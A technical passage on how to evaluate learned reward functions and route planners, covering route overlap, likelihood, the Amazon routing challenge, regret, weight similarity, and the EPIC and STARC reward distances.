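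A reward model can be checked before training by running the initial policy, labelling each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and seeing whether the model scores the wrong-object failures above the runs they compete with. In nine studies, this check correctly predicted whether training with the reward model would increase such failures more than training with a true measure of success did. Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. The check took at most 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single round of training, but it requires someone to know which kind of failure to look for.

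## Comparing routes and the order of steps

A planner can match a driver's travel time, number of turns and preferences and still choose different streets. To check for this, an evaluator overlays the planned route on the driver's. On a delivery round, where the planner and the driver visit the same addresses, the evaluator compares the order of the stops instead. Like feature counts, both comparisons need only a record of what the driver did.

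### Measuring overlap

*Shared distance* is the percentage of a route's length that the planned and demonstrated routes share. Suppose route A is 5 km long. Route B follows it for 4 km and then cuts through side streets, for a total of 4.4 km. Route C shares only 1 km with A. Route F takes as many minutes and turns as A but shares no street with it.

| Planned route | Share of A's distance | True loss |
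|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 2 |
| C | 20% | 4 |
| F | 0% | 0 |

Shared distance correctly ranks B above C, but it ranks F last, although the driver would be just as happy with F as with A. Whether this matters depends on the planner's purpose. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend routes and also to warn drivers about traffic problems ahead. F is as good a recommendation as A, but a warning system that predicts F will check for problems on the wrong streets.

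The result also depends on which route's length the evaluator divides by. The 4 km that A and B share is 80% of A but 91% of B. If the evaluator divides by A's length, a planner that follows A but circles the block ten times before parking still scores 100%. *Intersection over union* lowers the score for such detours because it divides the shared distance by the total length of all streets on either route. For A and B, that is 4 km out of 5.4 km, or 74%.

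A *near-complete match* is a trip on which the two routes share at least a set percentage of their distance, often 90%. Route B passes if the evaluator divides the shared distance by B's length, but fails if the evaluator divides it by A's. The threshold allows small differences, such as a different car park entrance, but it also allows 200 metres on a toll bridge. Routes below the threshold get no partial credit, so C and F score the same. An *exact match* requires 100%.

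When a driver splits trips between two equally good routes, a planner that returns a single route cannot get a perfect score, even if it uses the driver's true preferences. If the driver takes A on half of all days and F on the other half, a planner that always picks A, or always picks F, shares 50% of the distance on average, and no single-route planner can do better. An evaluator can estimate this limit by checking how often the driver repeats a route between the same two places.

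Overlap suits planners that choose between streets. To compare exact paths along a street, researchers usually measure displacement error, the distance between a car's planned and recorded positions.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and Porto

In their 2008 study of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues gave each model the start and destination of 7,403 test trips and compared its predicted routes with the real ones. The simplest model predicted the fastest route, using the speed of each road. The others learned from the drivers how to score routes. Maximum margin planning chooses a scoring rule that ranks the driver's route clearly above the alternatives. The action-based model assumes that drivers choose turn by turn, favouring turns from which the best remaining route scores well.

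| Model | Shared distance | 90% matches | Average log-probability of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model was best on every metric, and the differences were statistically significant. Its routes shared 78.79% of the distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 72% for the fastest-route model, which learned nothing from the drivers. Learning from the drivers' trips closed less than a quarter of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Without the baseline, the 78.79% would make learning seem to contribute far more than it did.

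Partial credit is one reason the baseline scores so well. The maximum-entropy model's routes matched less than 90% of the distance on 47% of trips. For the overall average to be 78.79%, those routes must still have matched between 55% and 66% of the distance on average. A predicted route has to start and finish in the right places, and there may be only one sensible main road or bridge in between.

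The two action-based rows use the same learned costs. The evaluator can take either the most probable route under the model or the lowest-cost route, and the scores differ slightly. A small difference between two methods may therefore come from how the researchers extracted a route rather than from what the methods learned.

Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar test on taxi trips in Porto, using 13,551 for training and 5,808 for testing. They scored four models by shared distance and by feature distance, the Euclidean gap between the two routes' kilometres on each kind of road. The models ranked in the same order on both metrics. The exact maximum-entropy algorithm came first, and a model that always took the shortest route came second. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights did roughly ten times worse on shared distance and roughly a thousand times worse on feature distance.

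The agreement is expected, because two routes that share nearly every street must also have nearly the same kilometres of motorway and local road. A high overlap therefore guarantees a small feature distance, but routes with a small feature distance can still have low overlap, as route F shows. The sizes of the differences are harder to compare, because shared distance cannot fall below zero, while feature distance grows with every extra kilometre in the wrong place.

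The 2008 algorithm did better than the fastest route in Pittsburgh but worse than the shortest route in Porto. Snoswell and colleagues attribute its weakness to the approximate gradients it uses in training. However, the Pittsburgh model may have benefited from having features for turns, which the Porto models lacked, or from being restricted to a set of reasonably good routes.

### The probability of the real trip

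Overlap metrics use only one predicted route from each model. If a model gives a probability to every route, an evaluator can instead ask how probable it made the trips that drivers really took. The usual score is the average *log-likelihood*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(\tau_i)$$

Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better. Many papers reverse the sign and report the *negative log-likelihood*, for which lower is better. Neither version works for a planner that returns a single route, because every other route then has a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is why some rows for Pittsburgh are blank.

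In Pittsburgh, the maximum-entropy model's average log probability of −6.85 means it gave a real trip a typical probability of about 1 in 940. The action-based model's average of −7.91 means about 1 in 2,700. The maximum-entropy model thus made the real trips almost three times as probable, although its routes shared only 1.5 percentage points more of the distance with them. The probabilities are low because a city has many similar routes between two points, and a model has to divide its probability among them.

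Adding an equally good alternative route lowers the likelihood of the demonstration. With the true costs, the maximum-entropy model gives route A a probability of 86% among the original five routes. If the evaluator adds route F, which has the same cost as A, the probability of A falls to 46% and its logarithm from −0.15 to −0.77, even though the model is still exactly right about the driver's preferences. Comparisons between models are still fair if they all use the same set of routes, but comparisons between studies are generally not fair.

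Likelihood can also show how a model treats ties. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same street. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model divides the probability at the first junction, so the route that starts on its own street gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. Its probabilities change on the way back because the junctions come in a different order. If the driver uses all three routes equally often, the average log-likelihood is −1.10 for the maximum-entropy model and −1.16 for the action-based one.

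Unlike overlap, likelihood depends on the scale of the costs. With learned objective 2, the model gives route A a probability of 79%. Doubling both weights leaves the order of the routes unchanged but raises the probability to 98%, compared with 86% under the true costs. If the driver always takes A, the log-likelihood will therefore be higher for the doubled version of the wrong objective than for the right one. This is because log-likelihood depends on the model's confidence as well as its ranking of the routes, and greater confidence raises it whenever the prediction is correct.

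### Exact matches in Google Maps

The largest test of this kind is by Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They learned rewards for a worldwide road network with 200 million states, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. Their main metric, "accuracy", is the share of trips where the planned route exactly matches the real one. They also report intersection over union, counted in road segments instead of kilometres, so a long stretch of motorway can count the same as a short side street.

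| Worldwide model for driving | Exact matches | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned rewards | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The hand-tuned penalties discourage things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report that learning improved accuracy by 15.9% relative to this model, or about 7 percentage points. The relative improvement in intersection over union is only 4%. As in Pittsburgh, the simple baselines already achieve much of the possible score, though exact matching leaves more room for improvement.

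Exact matching is strict because the average car trip in the data has about 100 road segments. If each segment were a separate choice, a planner would have to get 99.3% of them right to match half of all trips. Trip length also makes scores hard to compare across datasets. In a test area of nine cities, the best model matched 55.6% of trips by moped and other two-wheelers and 50.3% of car trips. The two-wheeler trips had fewer than half as many segments on average, so the higher score does not mean that riders are more predictable at each junction.

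Barnes and colleagues also tried different kinds of reward function in the nine cities. These are the results for car trips with maximum-entropy training:

| Reward function | Exact matches | Intersection over union | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the road features | 45.2% | 69.4% | 4.44 |
| Separate weight for each road segment | 49.2% | 70.9% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus separate weights | 50.1% | 70.6% | 2.89 |

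Separate weights beat the linear function on both overlap metrics but have a far worse likelihood, probably because log-likelihood has no lower limit. A model with millions of separate weights can penalize a street extremely heavily even though a later driver uses it, and one trip with almost no probability can outweigh hundreds of good predictions. The same trip is only one miss when counting exact matches. Exact matches and overlap are closer to what users of a navigation app experience, because the app shows the best route it can find. Likelihood is more relevant for a system that has to estimate how likely a driver is to turn left, since it needs good probabilities.

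The learning methods differ very little. Barnes and colleagues' new algorithm beat the next-best one by 0.23 percentage points on car trips (p = 0.051) and 0.18 on two-wheeler trips (p = 0.122). They call both gains statistically significant, but neither meets the usual 5% threshold. They note that their test is conservative because they evaluated both algorithms on the same trips. They found no significant difference in intersection over union.

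Some of the improvement over the baselines came from correcting the map. In Nottingham, the road data marked a street as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model with separate weights learned a large bonus for the gated segment, which cancelled the error. This correction is useful to drivers, but the bonus is not evidence of how people feel about gates.

The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation. When a driver follows the suggested route, the trip reflects the app's suggestion as well as the driver's own preferences. A planner similar to the app's will match such trips more often, even if drivers would have chosen other routes unprompted.

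### Comparing the order of stops

Overlap ignores order, which is the main thing a delivery driver has to decide. Comparing two orders position by position is too harsh. If the driver visits five stops in the order 1-2-3-4-5 and the plan is 2-3-4-5-1, no stop is in the right position, although only one has moved.

*Edit distance* avoids this problem by counting the fewest changes that turn one sequence into the other. In the standard version, named after Vladimir Levenshtein, the permitted changes are inserting, deleting or substituting one item. Deleting stop 1 from the end of the plan and inserting it at the start gives the driver's order, so the edit distance is 2. A computer finds the minimum by working through the two sequences from the start. If $E(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ items of one and the first $j$ items of the other, then

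$$E(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} E(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{delete} \\ E(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{insert} \\ E(i-1,j-1) + c & \text{keep or substitute} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two current items are the same and 1 if they differ. Replacing these fixed costs with travel times makes it cheap to confuse two neighbouring houses and expensive to confuse two houses on opposite sides of a city.

Edit distance gives credit for keeping parts of the demonstrated sequence intact, but it penalises an equally good order, such as visiting two neighbours the other way round. Weighting edits by travel time nearly removes that penalty, but only because the houses are close together. Swapping two distant stops still adds a large penalty, even if the driver wouldn't mind.

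### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021, Amazon held a contest to imitate its delivery drivers, with scientific support from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data. Entrants received 6,112 past routes for training, and the organisers set aside another 3,072 for testing. For each test route, a program received the list of stops and had to propose an order as close as possible to the driver's. Amazon had labelled each training route as low, medium or high quality, based on driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The test set contained only high-quality routes.

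The score combines two ways of comparing the orders. As *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) explains, it multiplies *sequence deviation* by the average travel-time cost of an edit:

$$\text{score} = \text{sequence deviation} \times \frac{\text{travel-time edit distance}}{\text{number of edits}}$$

Lower is better, and identical sequences score 0. In the organisers' presentation, Winkenbach and Merchán (2021), in *Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, told entrants that sequence deviation lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the order of the stops, not on the distances between them. The calculation starts by looking up each planned stop's position in the driver's order, which gives a list $g_1, \dots, g_n$. One formula that fits this description adds up the jumps between neighbouring positions, after subtracting the minimum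 jump of 1:

$$\text{sequence deviation} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\left(|g_i - g_{i-1}| - 1\right)$$

For the order 2-3-4-5-1, the jumps are 1, 1, 1 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each leaves a total of 3, and multiplying by 2/20 gives 0.3. Here are some other orders, with the plain edit distance and Kendall's tau for comparison:

| Planned order | Sequence deviation | Edit distance | Kendall's tau |
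|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3-4-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-3-2-4-5 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2-3-4-5-1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1-4-2-5-3 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5-4-3-2-1 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

With this formula, a completely reversed route has a deviation of 0, the same as a perfect match, but the worst possible tau. The edit distance cannot correct this because it is multiplied by the deviation, which makes the whole score zero. The metrics also differ in less extreme cases. The route 2-3-4-5-1 has a better deviation than 1-4-2-5-3 because it keeps neighbouring stops together, but a worse tau because fewer pairs of stops are in the right order.

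Including the depot makes little difference on long routes. If the list begins with the depot at position 0, the reversed five-stop route starts with a jump from 0 to 5, and its deviation rises to 0.27. The test routes had 142 stops on average, and at that length the jump adds only 0.014, compared with an average deviation of about 0.66 for a random order.

There is some reason to tolerate a reversed route, since driving a loop backwards can take about as long. However, the average test route had about 18 packages with delivery windows, and reversing it would move morning deliveries to the afternoon.

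Dividing by the number of edits creates a different problem, because an additional mistake can improve a plan's score. Suppose a driver visits ten stops in order, and a plan swaps stops 2 and 9, which are ten minutes apart. By the formula above, its deviation is 0.53. Correcting it takes two substitutions of ten minutes each, so the score is 0.53 × 10, or 5.3 if we measure travel time in minutes. A second plan makes the same mistake and also swaps stops 5 and 6, which are a tenth of a minute apart. Its deviation is higher, at 0.58, but its edits average only 5.05 minutes, so it gets a much better (lower) score of 2.9.

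### What the entrants matched

The winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun, specialise in route optimisation. They report in *Just Passing Through* that their program scored 0.0248, ahead of 0.0353 for second place and 0.0391 for third. Scores were much closer further down, with 0.0484 in fifth place and 0.0504 in ninth. The scores have no natural unit, and because of the averaging problem, a small gap between two of them is weak evidence that one program matched the drivers' routes more closely.

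In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) calculated the fastest possible tour for each of 1,107 high-quality training routes and found that the drivers' tours took 12.9% longer on average. Finding the fastest tour would not have reproduced the drivers' routes. The winning program therefore extracted rules from past routes, such as which groups of stops drivers keep together, and searched for a fast tour that broke as few of them as possible. It produced the tours closest to the drivers' without inferring a reward function.

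Amazon's software computed a tour for each of these routes, and the drivers adjusted it as they went along. Amazon did not release the computed tours. Cook and colleagues suspect that the large-scale patterns in the data come mainly from Amazon's algorithms, and that the drivers' preferences appear in local changes. A program could therefore have gotten much of its score by reproducing patterns that came from the software.

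After the contest, Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) tried to learn the drivers' costs directly in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*. Like inverse reinforcement learning, *inverse optimisation* looks for costs that would make the driver's tour the best one. Amazon divides each city into small planning zones, and the method learned a cost for travelling from each zone to every other. A low cost means drivers tend to go straight from the first zone to the second, even if a different zone is closer.

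The learning algorithm repeats these steps for each training route:

1. Raise the cost of every link on the driver's tour by 1 and lower the cost of every other link by 1.
2. Find the cheapest tour with these temporary costs.
3. In the permanent costs, reduce the cost of links that only the driver used and increase the cost of links that only the computed tour used.

The temporary changes put the driver's tour at a disadvantage, so the algorithm keeps adjusting the costs until that tour wins by at least the number of links that appear in one tour but not the other. This number is also a way of comparing routes, and it differs from Amazon's score. A link from zone 1 to zone 2 is different from a link in the opposite direction, so a reversed tour shares no links with the original. It therefore counts as completely wrong in training, even though the sequence deviation formula above gives it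 a perfect score.

The final version combined the learned costs with penalties based on patterns the researchers found in the training routes. The second- and third-place entrants had used similar penalties. This version scored 0.0319, which would have come second in the contest. That is a good result, especially since Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues report that the contest entries based on inverse reinforcement learning did poorly. But its developers had an advantage over the entrants, because they could read about the winning approaches first.

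A small demonstration in the same paper shows that an algorithm can match example routes perfectly after barely changing its initial costs. Two vans had to serve five customers, and the true costs were the straight-line distances between them. The algorithm started with the same cost for every link and reproduced the example routes exactly after two updates. At the step size used, two updates can change a cost by at most 0.04%, so the learned costs were still almost identical to one another.

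## What an agreement score shows about the learned objective

An algorithm can match every example route and still learn little about the objective behind them. Evaluators use *regret* to measure how much worse the chosen routes are than the best routes under the true objective, and *weight similarity* to measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones. Both metrics require knowing the true objective, so researchers mostly use them in simulations.

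### Regret and weight similarity

Let $w$ be the true weights and $\hat w$ the learned ones. The best trajectory under the true weights is $\tau^*$, and the planner, which uses the learned weights, picks $\hat\tau$. Then

$$\text{regret} = w \cdot f(\tau^*) - w \cdot f(\hat\tau) \qquad\qquad \text{weight similarity} = \frac{w \cdot \hat w}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \hat w \rVert}$$

Weight similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, whatever their size.

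Regret is the true loss from the earlier route comparisons, so it is 2 for learned objective 1, which picks route B, and 0 for learned objective 2, which picks A. The true weights on minutes and turns are (1, 1), compared with (1, 0) for objective 1 and (0.1, 1) for objective 2, so the weight similarities are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.71 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.1 + 1}{\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{1.01}} = 0.77$$

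Regret and weight similarity both favour objective 2, but the ranking by weight similarity depends on the units, while the ranking by regret does not. If time is in hours, the true weights become (60, 1), and the weight similarity is 0.9999 for objective 1 and 0.989 for objective 2. Weight similarity favours objective 1 whenever the unit of time is longer than about 67 seconds.

### A second town

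Now suppose the driver moves to a town with only two routes to work. One takes 8 minutes with 6 turns, and the other takes 11 minutes with 4 turns. Their true costs are 14 and 15. Objective 1 picks the faster route and has a regret of 0. Objective 2 scores the routes at 6.8 and 5.1, picks the slower one and has a regret of 1.

Which objective is better therefore depends on where the evaluator tests them. Across trips in both towns, objective 1 has a lower average loss if more than two thirds of the trips are in the second town.

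For a real driver, the evaluator couldn't work out these regrets from the recorded choices, because the choices before and after the roadworks showed only that avoiding a turn is worth between 20 seconds and 3 minutes. In the second town, the faster route is better if avoiding a turn is worth less than 90 seconds, and the slower route is better if it is worth more. Depending on the true value, objective 1 could lose up to 3 minutes there, or objective 2 up to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

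Regret and weight similarity also respond differently to small changes in the weights:

| Minutes per turn in the learned objective | Weight similarity | Regret, first town | Regret, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (objective 1) | 0.71 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (true value) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 (objective 2) | 0.77 | 0 | 1 |

Weight similarity changes smoothly, while regret stays constant until the planner switches routes, at which point regret jumps. In the second town, an objective with a similarity of 0.97 does worse than one with 0.71.

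### How far the two measures can mislead

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, studied this problem for robots that learn what a user wants. They call weight similarity "alignment". Their simplest example is a robot that drives at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. The user cares equally about the length of the path and its jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. Two sets of learned weights miss the true ones by the same amount in opposite directions:

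| Weights on length and jerk | Weight similarity | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Weight similarity can't distinguish the two estimates, while regret is lower for the jerk-averse weights with one goal and for the length-averse weights with the other. The paper also reports *relative reward*, the true reward of the chosen path as a fraction of the best available (inverted when rewards are negative, so that 1 is the best score). For the second goal, it prints .1 for the weights 0.6 and 0.4, which must be a misprint for 1, since the regret is 0.

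Wilde and Alonso-Mora then proved two worst-case results. The first is that regret has no upper limit for any weight similarity below 1, however close. Suppose a driver counts a turn as 1 minute and the learned objective counts it as 1.1, which gives a similarity of 0.999. If a route saves 100 turns but takes 105 minutes longer, the planner chooses it because the learned objective counts the saved turns as 110 minutes. The driver counts them as only 100, and so loses 5 minutes. If both differences are a thousand times larger, the driver loses 5,000. Whenever the learned exchange rate differs from the true one, some trade-off lies between the two rates, and scaling it up makes the loss as large as desired.

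The second theorem is that a high relative reward in training doesn't guarantee any relative reward above 0 in testing. Objective 1 has a perfect relative reward of 1 in the second town. A third town might have one route that takes 10 minutes with 2 turns and another that takes 9 minutes with 1,000 turns. The second route would rank higher under Objective 1, giving a relative reward of 12/1,009, or about 0.01. Adding more turns to that route brings the relative reward as close to 0 as desired.

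No city has such routes, and an evaluator who knows the learned weights can rule out the worst cases. For example, Objective 2 gets the value of minutes relative to turns wrong by a factor of ten, so its relative reward can't fall below 0.1 on any choice of routes. The theorems are about what an evaluator can conclude from one score alone.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated three tasks to see how often the measures disagree in less extreme cases: a wheeled robot reaching a goal near people, a car driving alongside another vehicle, and a robot arm serving drinks. They generated 100 random sets of weights, took one as the user's and treated all of them as possible estimates. For each estimate, they calculated its weight similarity and the relative reward of the resulting trajectory. They did this for 1,000 combinations of users and planning problems. They also compared relative reward in a training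 problem with relative reward in other problems from the same task.

| Task | Weight similarity and relative reward | Relative reward in training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks | 0.42 | 0.80 |

These Spearman correlations are averages, and individual cases varied widely. For the wheeled robot, the correlation between weight similarity and relative reward ranged from −0.36 to 0.97. For some users, almost every estimate with a similarity above 0.5 was close to optimal, but for one user, estimates with a similarity of about 0.95 got less than a quarter of the normalised relative reward.

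Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the correlation between training and testing as weak for both the wheeled robot and the car. The car's Pearson correlation of 0.48 fits that description, but its Spearman correlation of 0.76 is fairly high. The estimates often ranked in roughly the same order on a training problem as on other driving problems, even though the sizes of the differences changed. Both correlations were high for the drink-serving task, although a few individual cases were negative.

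The estimates were random, whereas a learning algorithm would discard weights that contradict the user's answers. The correlations therefore provide little evidence of how well either measure ranks two algorithms whose estimates are both close to the truth.

Testing on several problems is the obvious remedy, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing some of them to expose errors. They also suggest adjusting the learned weights afterwards. Many sets of weights do equally well in training, so a designer could choose the set with the best worst-case result on other problems.

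The most useful weights for planning may not fit the evidence. Suppose a driver counts each turn as either half a minute or three minutes of extra driving, and the evaluator can't tell which. The driver has three routes: 10 minutes with 6 turns, 12 minutes with 4 turns, and 16 minutes with 2 turns. Planning with half a minute per turn picks the fastest route, which could be 6 minutes worse than the best route once turns are counted. Planning with three minutes picks the slowest, which could be 4 minutes worse. Planning with 1.5 minutes picks the middle route, which is at most 2 minutes worse, although 1.5 is certainly wrong. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show more generally that the best reward to use depends on the application and need not be one of the rewards compatible with the data.

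### Average and worst-case regret

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's first theorem requires unbounded feature differences. If the features are bounded, keeping the weight errors small does limit regret. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and make the weights sum to 1. If the absolute weight errors sum to $\epsilon$, the learned objective's score for any option is off by at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case, the score is $\epsilon$ too low for the best option and $\epsilon$ too high for another, so the regret is at most $2\epsilon$.

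Their simulations show how loose this bound can be. The task was to choose one of five candidates, for example to receive a donated kidney, based on five features. An algorithm learned how much weight a person gave each feature from their answers to questions about which of two candidates they preferred. The simulated person was sometimes torn or indifferent but had to answer anyway. In one version they flipped a coin, in another they used the most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate, and in a third they picked the candidate most like themselves. The algorithm did not account for any of these habits.

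| Answer when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret is measured as a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case regret as a share of the largest possible difference. The errors in the weights were 14% to 24% of the maximum, so $\epsilon$ was 0.28 to 0.48. The bound therefore allows a regret of 0.56 to 0.96, where 1 is the largest possible, which is far above the average losses.

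All three sets of weights look nearly perfect if only average regret is reported. Average regret also ranks the coin flip ahead of the most important feature, but worst-case regret reverses that order. Flanigan and Si explain that someone who relies too much on their most important feature distorts the weights in a direction they do care about, so even the worst mistakes are less serious.

In these simulations, weight similarity tracked average regret closely, unlike in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's experiments. One likely reason is that Flanigan and Si averaged regret across 300 decisions. Regret jumps at different weights in different decisions, and averaging smooths them out. Weight similarity may therefore be a reasonable guide to performance across many varied decisions, but a poor one for any particular town.

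### Low error on the data, high regret afterwards

Another common check measures how accurately a learned reward function predicts the true reward on data it wasn't trained on. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that a reward function can do well on this check and still produce a policy with high regret, which the paper calls an *error-regret mismatch*. This happens mainly because a planner searches for whatever scores highest, including situations that the dataset hardly covers.

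Suppose 99.6% of the trips in a dataset follow route A and 0.1% follow each of four other routes. A learned cost function is exactly right except that it gives route B, one of those four, a cost of 9 instead of 14. Its average error over the trips is only 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, but a planner using this cost function will always pick B, whose true cost is 2 more than the best route's, so its regret is 2.

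The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret. In the example, B looks better than A only if the cost function's errors on the two routes add up to more than 2. An average error below 0.002 rules this out. However, the threshold depends on the data. If B made up only one trip in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.000002. The paper also proves that, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch between error and regret.

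A low test error is therefore strong evidence only if the evaluator knows that the data covers the routes a planner might choose. The result shows that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, as is usual in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It doesn't show that mismatches are common, or that any particular dataset will produce one.

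Earlier experiments had shown that good behaviour can hide this kind of error. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned reward functions from simulated preferences while training a policy on them. They then froze each reward function and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward function had captured the task, the new policy should have done about as well as the original.

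On a simulated running robot, training the original policy longer between rounds of questions improved its performance but made the new policies worse. With eight million training steps, most of the clips the algorithm compared showed good running. With one million, the clips covered good and bad running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward function in the longer runs learned to distinguish between good runs but was trained on too little of the bad running that every new policy starts with.

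The cause was easier to see in a smaller test with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely left that room, so the data contained little about the outer one, where the learned reward was sometimes high by accident. Some new policies went there and earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five separately trained reward functions evened out these accidental peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so an evaluator who looked only at their behaviour would have seen no reason to use it.

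### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Training a policy takes resources and has an uncertain outcome, and testing it shows only what the reward encourages in the test environment. Adam Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing reward functions directly in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). Like weight similarity, their distance is based on an angle, but between rewards instead of weights. It doesn't depend on units, because the penalty for a minute of driving is the same whether the program records it as one minute or 60 seconds.

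The distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it has two steps. The first removes potential shaping, the kind of bonus that cancels out over a trip. EPIC replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. Suppose shaping has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ then contains $-\gamma\Phi(s')$, and $-R(s,A,S')$ contains $+\Phi(s)$, which cancel the addition. What remains is an average that is the same for every state, and the last term removes it.

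The second step calculates the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions over random transitions and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Doubling every reward doesn't change it, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward, even in an environment where actions have different effects.

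*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that also ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. In the earlier motorway example, a penalty for taking the exit and a larger penalty for a jam have the same average in the original city, so the STARC distance between the two reward functions is 0, but their EPIC distance is not. If jams become more likely, the recalculated STARC distance is above 0, because it depends on the environment's probabilities, which EPIC doesn't use.

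The standard way to calculate a STARC distance starts with a fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, whose expected future reward from state $s$ is $V(s)$. It replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\right] - V(s)$$

which is how much better it is to take action $a$ and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start. The program then divides each adjusted reward function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

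A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank every policy in the same order. For larger distances, Skalse and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret. If the learned reward $\hat R$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\right) d(R, \hat R)$$

where $J$ is the expected true reward, $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant. There is also a matching lower limit, so a large distance means that some change of policy which looks like an improvement under the learned reward would lose a lot of true reward. The theorem guarantees that $U$ exists, but the evaluator needs its value for the environment in question to turn a distance into a number of minutes.

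EPIC has no such lower limit, and its upper limit is relative to the size of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues argue that comparing a loss with the difference between the best and worst policies matters more. If every route takes between 100 and 101 minutes, losing one minute is small compared with the trip, but it is the most time a driver can lose by choosing a bad route.

In one experiment, researchers tested 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78, and STARC's was 0.86 with the same norms and 0.87 with better ones. An unsuitable pair of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's adjusted rewards to 0.05, so the choice of norms can matter more than the choice between EPIC and STARC.

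Estimates are much less accurate in larger environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with several others. The estimated distance was 0.90 for a version that differed only by potential shaping, where the exact value is 0, and 1.71 for the negated reward, where the exact value is 2. Sampling noise seems to have moved both estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, but the 0.90 is not evidence that the shaped reward is wrong.

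### Rewards for moves that nobody observed

EPIC's averages include moves between arbitrary pairs of states, and many of these moves are impossible. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 transitions if every square can lead to every other. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. A learned reward function may have no meaningful values for the rest, so including them can distort the distance.

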